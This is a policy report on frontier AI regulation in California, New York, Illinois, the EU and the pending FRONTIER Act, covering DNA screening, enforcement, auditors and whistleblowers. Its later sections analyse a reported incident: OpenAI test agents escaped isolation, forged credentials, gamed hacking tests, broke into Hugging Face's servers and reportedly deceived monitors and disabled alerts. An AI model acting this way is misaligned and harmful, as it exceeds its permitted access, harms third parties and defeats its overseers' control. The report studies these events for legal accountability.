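None of the state laws exempts open-weight or foreign developers. The New York and Illinois laws cover models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Since "deploy" includes making a model available to a third party, a Chinese company that lets New Yorkers download its weights probably deploys the model there. California's law has no express territorial limit and may apply outside the state, according to Morrison Foerster.

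Enforcing these duties against a foreign developer is much harder. The state would have to show that training took more than 10^26 operations, and the developer may never have disclosed the number. If the state won, it could fine the company, but a company with no American assets could ignore the fine, and copies of the model would remain in use. None of the laws puts a duty on the websites that host the weights.

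The EU requires foreign developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the Union, so that regulators have at least a contact there. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

This gap matters most for China, where AI companies are more likely to publish their models' weights. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that publishing weights makes Chinese AI harder to govern through model safeguards, and that Chinese developers have also done worse at keeping their models from giving dangerous biological help.

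### A model used only inside the company

The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a law that applied only on release would not have covered them. The state laws avoid this gap for large developers by requiring both their frameworks and their confidential risk summaries to officials to cover internal use.

In Illinois, developers must send the summaries every quarter unless they and the agency agree on another schedule, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A model put into use the day after one summary could run for nearly three months before officials read about it. The public could wait much longer, because developers must publish a report on a model only when they deploy it to somebody else. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries.

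The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries and make very large developers submit their internal use to an outside assessor. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Much of that work happens before any release. The EU's duties are less clear for models used only internally, because they depend on a company placing a model on the European market, and lawyers can dispute whether such models count.

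### Should small and open developers be exempt?

The main argument for exempting small developers is cost. A framework and an audit need about the same staff whether a company earns $50 million or $50 billion, so the burden is heavier on the smaller company and may protect the larger one from competition. Representative Jay Obernolte made a version of this argument for the federal bill's tiers in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, saying that regulation should keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

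Developers who publish their models' weights also argue that outside researchers can examine these models, and that a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. They say they can't monitor what people do with their copies, so a duty to monitor them would amount to a ban on publishing weights. They also argue that if American companies stopped publishing weights, users would still have the Chinese models.

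The argument against the exemption is that harm doesn't depend on the developer's revenue. The exemption also protects few hobbyists, because 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million on the ten thousand chips in the first section, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Any company that can pay for that can also pay a few specialists to test the model. Developers of open models can prevent misuse only before they publish the models.

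These arguments can be partly reconciled. It makes sense to exempt small developers from yearly audits and open-weight developers from monitoring their users. But neither argument justifies letting a company publish frontier weights without first testing for weapons uplift. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this position, since it lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment and public report.

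### Duties on companies that make DNA

Another approach is to regulate a later step by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs this physical material and usually buys it from a company. Screening works the same way whether the attacker used a hosted chatbot, an altered open model or a specialised design tool. It doesn't address chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or AI agents that attack computers.

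According to ChinaTalk, the supplier compares each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the years after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002.

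AI could make DNA screening less reliable by designing a sequence that does the same harm as a known one but looks different. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a federal standard would require suppliers to detect harmful sequences by their function starting October 13, but that the promised guidance had not appeared.

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027:

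- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences.
- Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

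A buyer that violates the policy can lose its funding and up to five years of eligibility. But the policy binds only people who take federal money, so the man with the biology degree could avoid it by paying for his own order. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

Congress could close that gap. A Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill on the subject, H.R. 10197, went to committee on August 31 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two chambers' bills and pass the result early in the next session.

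According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a June 2026 letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders. The AI companies risked little by signing, since suppliers would bear most of the cost. The manufacturers' support is more significant, although those that already screen would benefit if their cheaper rivals had to screen too.

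Britain published voluntary guidance on screening nucleic acid synthesis orders in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties in its Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep access to the American market. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. The rules would work best if foreign suppliers screened every order, because a supplier that screened only its American orders could still sell to customers elsewhere without screening them.

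Even a good screening system would miss some dangerous orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity group. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. Someone who tried three suppliers at random would have about a 63% chance of getting the order filled at least once, but also a 98% chance of being flagged by at least one supplier. Much would therefore depend on how quickly suppliers reported flagged orders and whether the police acted before another supplier shipped the DNA.

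## Who checks compliance, and what can they do about a breach?

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek fines, but none of the three laws lets officials shut down a model. Officials also depend largely on developers to report when something has gone wrong. The European Commission can impose much larger fines and restrict a model's sale. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

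Latham & Watkins supply most of the state figures in the table, and the bill text on Representative Trahan's website supplies the last row.

| Measure | Who enforces it | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Outside audit | Power to stop a model | Private right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | None | None | Only for whistleblowers |
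| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general; the Department of Financial Services receives reports | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | None | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Attorney general, who also receives reports with the state emergency agency | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly, from 2028 | None | None |
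| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, but firms that build on a model can complain |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | Yearly compliance audit; for very large developers, also an adequacy assessment at least every six months | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | None against developers |

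The penalties in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law appears to set no fine for failing to do so.

The European Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, and before fining a developer it must send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. It appears to have issued no fines by early December, since a first fine would be major news. It may have requested documents or changes to a model without outsiders knowing, because such requests need not become public.

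### Would the fines deter a rich company?

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. A company with that revenue earns about $124,000 a minute, which gives a sense of scale:

- A $1 million fine is about eight minutes of revenue.
- A $3 million fine for a repeat violation is about 24 minutes.
- The European maximum of 3% is $1.95 billion, or about 11 days.

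The actual maximum fine in Europe could be much lower for a company growing this fast, because the Commission would base it on turnover from the previous financial year.

The chance of getting caught matters too. Suppose a developer with this revenue has promised not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, but releases it two weeks early. Suppose also that the early release earns an extra $20 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue over two weeks, and that the state has a one in four chance of discovering the breach and winning the maximum fine.

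| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | $1 million | $250,000 |
| $1 million a day for 14 days | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | About $91 million |
| 3% of revenue | $1.95 billion | About $488 million |

Under California's law, the laboratory profits from breaking its promise. It would also profit under the FRONTIER Act if it finished its test two weeks later and the violation ended there. A daily penalty grows only while the breach continues, and in this example it would take 80 days to cancel the gain. The penalty would work much better against a developer that refuses to hire an auditor or keeps withholding a report.

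Besides being fined, a company that breaches its duties may lose customers, and people who suffer harm can use the state's findings in a negligence case. Like the fine, these consequences depend on someone discovering the breach.

### Two kinds of outside check

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the requirement to follow the developer's own framework. The auditor must also explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

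A compliance audit like this is only as demanding as the framework. If a developer has promised only "appropriate steps before release, which may include external testing", it could pass the audit by holding one internal meeting and doing no external testing. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor would have to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, including whether such a meeting is a sensible precaution when the risk is an epidemic.

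Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy, because an auditor can check documents and dates against a written promise, while anyone assessing adequacy has to judge the danger itself.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment from a licensed independent verification organization. That duty would not begin until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first organization able to take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

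### What happens after a bad assessment

Suppose a licensed organization finds that users can easily get around a model's safeguards against weapons requests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main steps would be:

1. **Day 0:** The organization sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The report lists the deficiency and recommends corrections.
2. **By day 14:** The developer tells the organization in writing what it has done or intends to do.
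3. **By day 21:** The organization gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. **By day 30:** The developer sends the department the framework, the main findings and the opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

A developer that misses a deadline or misrepresents the findings faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The organization can refer violations to the US attorney general and to participating state attorneys general. But if the developer replies on time that it disagrees and will change nothing, it has followed the procedure, even if the organization calls the response inadequate. The bill contains no separate fine for an unfavorable opinion. The department could order another assessment, but that might produce the same opinion.

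The bill provides a faster route if the organization decides that the weakness poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The organization must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before any order is issued, unless the danger is too urgent.

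A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of that request. A final order can follow. It lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model, versions merged with another model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

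These orders could cost a developer far more than a fine. If all of a company's $65 billion annual revenue depended on one model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $8 billion, four times the maximum European fine in the illustration. A loss that large is a strong reason for the developer to cooperate, but also for an official to hesitate when the evidence is uncertain.

The bill's wording leaves the limits of this power unclear. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. On a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today already meets the definition, even if any attack is years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but ordinary courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional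 grounds.

Under one clause, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

### California's proposed shutdown power

On November 16, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations that would give the state a similar power. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency, officials would need strong evidence that a catastrophe is close or that people could well lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to block it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would normally have to wait for a final order before going to court.

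The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), adds that companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. A shutdown order has no effect if the company can't carry it out. SB 53 does not require developers to keep a working shutdown capability. An earlier draft required them only to disclose whether they had one, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in 2025.

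The recommendations also include state safety standards, mandatory assessments by licensed organizations and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The state could limit how much computing power a company uses to have AI systems design their successors. None of these recommendations is law. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode arguing for the plan, that the legislature returns on December 7 and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to follow through.

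### Who pays the assessor, and who can sue it

Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both prohibit the developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibit the developer from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that writes a critical report could lose the next year's contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

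Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with the credit-rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a shared fund that pays the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The November recommendations ask California to consider having officials assign evaluators to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Evaluators would then not have to fear losing a client, though a company could still make their work difficult by delaying access.

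The FRONTIER Act carries a different risk, because it would shield licensed verification organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If an organization carelessly approved a model that then helped someone start an epidemic, the victims' families could not sue it for carelessness. They would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Businesses that lost only property could not sue it.

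Without this immunity, qualified organizations might refuse the work, because no assessor could pay or insure against even a share of the $137 billion that an attack with 10,000 deaths might cost. But immunity for carelessness is more protection than this problem requires, since Congress could cap the damages instead.

Under the bill, a careless organization would mainly risk losing its licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. An organization could protect itself by recommending every correction it could think of, which would make it harder to see which ones mattered.

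### California's two auditor laws

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, California's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set up a process for selecting and regulating independent verification organizations. These are auditors the agency designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable methods. The act does not require any developer to hire one, so the November recommendations propose making assessments mandatory.

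An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a reason to volunteer for certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, which would also have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

California's *AB 1405* creates a public registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would likely impair their independence. They also may not retaliate against their own employees for whistleblowing. A state agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the attorney general.

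These rules address obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor can comply with all of them and still want the client back next year.

### What enforcers may never see

An attorney general can act only on breaches the office knows about, and a developer that decides an event was not a critical safety incident might not report it. Letting the public report incidents helps with attacks that outsiders can see, but not with a broken promise inside a company. In California, the incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the public gets a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

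Redaction limits outside checks even where a law requires an audit. In Illinois the state receives the redacted version, so the attorney general may have to open an investigation to read the rest. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department and the US attorney general the full adequacy assessment on request, and officials could challenge redactions in the public version.

Expertise is a harder problem, and it can be expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, METR examined records from about 1,200 OpenAI agents, including more than 70,000 messages. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading and used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI donated. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

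For comparison, California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running a 2025 version of AB 1405's auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). At $400,000 each, the computing credits for 13 to 25 such investigations would cost about the same, not counting the investigators' pay.

Few organisations could do these audits. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors in Illinois because traditional auditors often know little about frontier models, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Illinois has allowed much less time for the auditing industry to grow than California's abandoned plan, which would not have made audits mandatory until 2030.

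The European Commission can also get warnings from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026. If the panel issues a "qualified alert" about a specific risk from a model, the Commission can use its investigative powers without waiting for the developer to report anything. But the panel still needs evidence, and the companies hold much of it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looks at how California could make SB 53 work despite these limits. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. The report identifies three choices that will shape the law's effect: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. It also says that California needs a stronger evaluation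 industry and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The choice about detail may matter most, because vague promises are hard to enforce. But California's agencies can't write binding rules on what a framework must contain, so unless the legislature acts, officials would have to rely on guidance and persuasion. The law also requires no audit and gives officials no right to test a model, so Singer and colleagues are generous in describing its approach as empowering governments to verify companies' claims.

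The later jobs of the report's contributors illustrate the competition for expertise. Since working on the report, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a third OpenAI.

### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they may know about a breach that leaves no evidence outside the company. If a developer releases a model before the promised laboratory test is complete, the engineer waiting for the results knows. If she tells the attorney general's office, it will know which documents to demand.

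California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 prohibit retaliation against employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue under SB 53, which creates no other private claim.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that the test was never finished probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor who ran part of it. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but California's legislators removed them, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. This omission is serious because developers often use outside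 specialists to test for weapons risks. The November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report dangers to public safety. The EU AI Act likewise relies on a general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors and former staff. The FRONTIER Act's July text would create no duty to protect whistleblowers and no right for them to sue, so employees would have to rely on other laws for protection.

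## What happened when the laws met a real incident?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody died or suffered a physical injury. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report within 72 hours, but it is still a bill. In November California sued OpenAI under older, more general laws, and no court has decided whether the company broke them.

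### The attack

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents running on them were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except June 27, which comes from Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

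- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some agents reaching the internet. The managers who handle the July problems do not know how significant this is.
- June 27: a monitoring tool alerts staff to suspicious activity, which they trace to the agents. The staff on call decide that the test need not stop.
- July 5: after the agents cause an outage, the security team begins repairs. OpenAI then resumes its hacking tests.
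- July 8: agents regain access to the internet and to each other.
- July 11 to 13: agents break into Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- July 20: OpenAI, which has been investigating a new alert since the day before, traces the attack to its own agents. It announces this on July 21.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, according to METR (2026), which investigated the attack with Redwood Research. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly. The attack lasted six days according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), but about two and a half days according to California's complaint.

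The agents were looking for answers to their test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already found an answer by cheating, but believed the automatic marking would reject it unless they had also used the intended method. OpenAI's marking didn't check the method, so the break-in gained them nothing. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

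### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and it lists four kinds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act lists the same four with fewer conditions, according to the bill text on Representative Trahan's website.

| Kind of incident | Reportable under SB 53 | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
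| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or someone altering or copying them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to elicit this, and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |

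**Access to weights.** In its account, OpenAI does not report that the agents copied or altered any model's weights, although they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Even if they had copied or altered weights, this clause would not apply, because nobody was hurt.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But they harmed far fewer than 50 people, and nobody has claimed $1 billion in damage. The state could argue that the attack might foreseeably have caused damage on that scale, and that the data theft was harm from that larger risk. Under this broader reading of the clause, an attack that injures 40 people can also count. To make this argument, the state would need evidence of how far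 the damage could have spread.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the clause covers only "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the bill in the same words before the vote, so legislators knew about the condition. If an agent wiped out a company's records at a cost of $900 million, its developer would not have to report that as a loss of control.

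SB 53's whistleblower section has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, access to weights also counts if it damages property, but loss of control still requires death or injury. Legislators therefore considered property damage but added it to only one of the two clauses.

OpenAI would have the most trouble escaping the deception clause, because it doesn't require injury. The agents forged administrator credentials, which is arguably a deceptive way to get past OpenAI's controls. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking skill, not whether the agents would deceive the company. OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited weaknesses without deceiving anyone, or that cheating on a test did not show a materially increased risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

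The state nevertheless said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. That conclusion is easy to defend on the first and third clauses, harder to defend on the second, and open to real doubt on the fourth.

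The gap made little difference to the public in this case, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed the attack within days. It matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company notices. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

### What a 72-hour rule would have changed

Under the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control alone would have made the attack reportable. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The deadline therefore depends on what the company knew, whether or not anyone there recognized that the facts pointed to an incident.

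On June 27, staff knew that agents were moving through OpenAI's network by means they were not supposed to have. If the bill had been in force and this counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, so even without its injury condition, a report on the same alert would not have been due until July 12, when the attack was already under way.

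An official who received the report on June 30 might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's staff did, but could have asked why the test was still running. OpenAI's lawyers and managers would also have had to read the report before sending it. The managers who dealt with the July outage might then have known about the earlier warning.

The bill does not define loss of control, so it could cover trivial incidents. An agent that deletes a file its user told it to keep has acted outside the user's limits, but no regulator needs to hear about it within three days. A company running thousands of agents might send so many trivial reports that officials overlook the serious ones. Congress could avoid this by requiring reports only when a model defeats a security control or gets into a system it has no permission to use. The Hugging Face attack and the events of June would both meet either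 test.

### The duty to keep a promise, and the Midas Project's complaint

Besides requiring incident reports, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, whether or not anyone is injured. If OpenAI's framework had promised specific controls on internal tests and OpenAI had not applied them in July, the company would have broken the law even though the attack was not reportable.

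The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation of this kind five months before the attack. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI treated this programming model as "High" in hacking ability under its framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards at this level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

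OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general appears to have taken no public action over the complaint.

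In contract law, courts tend to read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. If courts instead give developers the benefit of the doubt, a developer can escape a penalty by writing unclearly and explaining afterwards what it meant. The legislature could prevent this by providing that the stricter reasonable reading applies until the developer publishes a correction.

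### OpenAI and the lawmakers respond

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

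The word "could" in this proposal improves on SB 53, because a developer would not have to wait for harm. But an incident qualifies only if it involves both a third party and confidential information, so an agent that seized control of OpenAI's own research cluster, as some did in July, would not qualify until it threatened someone else. This part of the proposal also requires only monitoring, which is less useful to a regulator if the developer can keep its findings to itself.

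Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, argued that Governor Newsom should have signed the first, SB 1047, according to Pho. He has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if it injured no one. An incident could meet that definition because a model was acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

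However, SB 1047's ban on using an unreasonably risky model made an exception for evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when the attack happened. Under the vetoed bill, officials would probably have learned about the problem sooner, but the bill would not have prohibited the test.

On September 4, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling for AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework and let outsiders verify it. The three said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that the framework was no replacement for government action (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

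Attorneys general could act without new legislation. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. Alabama, which has no frontier AI law like California's, announced a subpoena on August 24, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

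### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena in early October, according to the California Department of Justice. On November 16 he filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither under SB 53.

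The first claim is under the **Unfair Competition Law**, which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. The state alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. California's computer crime statute would be an obvious law to cite, but most of its offences require someone to act knowingly, and OpenAI's managers did not know about the attack while it was happening.

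To show that OpenAI's statements were "fraudulent," the state only has to prove that they were likely to deceive the public. Bonta says that OpenAI assured people it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI could reply that such assurances are too general for anyone to rely on. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework.

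The second claim is **public nuisance**, which in California means an unreasonable interference with something that a whole community or a considerable number of people are entitled to enjoy. A court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

Beyond the Hugging Face hack, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that other incidents involved software repositories and government databases. It describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside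 the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the allegations are true, OpenAI may have had to report some of these incidents under SB 53's deception clause.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

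None of this is a finding, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

### What the state could win

California wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it gained through unfair competition. Those profits may be hard to identify, since the model mainly responsible for the attack was never on sale. The state would have to show that careless testing saved the company money or brought other products to market sooner.

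The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. This is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. The third row covers a hypothetical case in which a million Californians saw a misleading statement.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $200,000 |
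| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Courts have accepted large numbers of violations in advertising cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual marketing communications as violations. The state therefore has a financial reason to focus on what OpenAI told the public, even though the break-in made the case famous.

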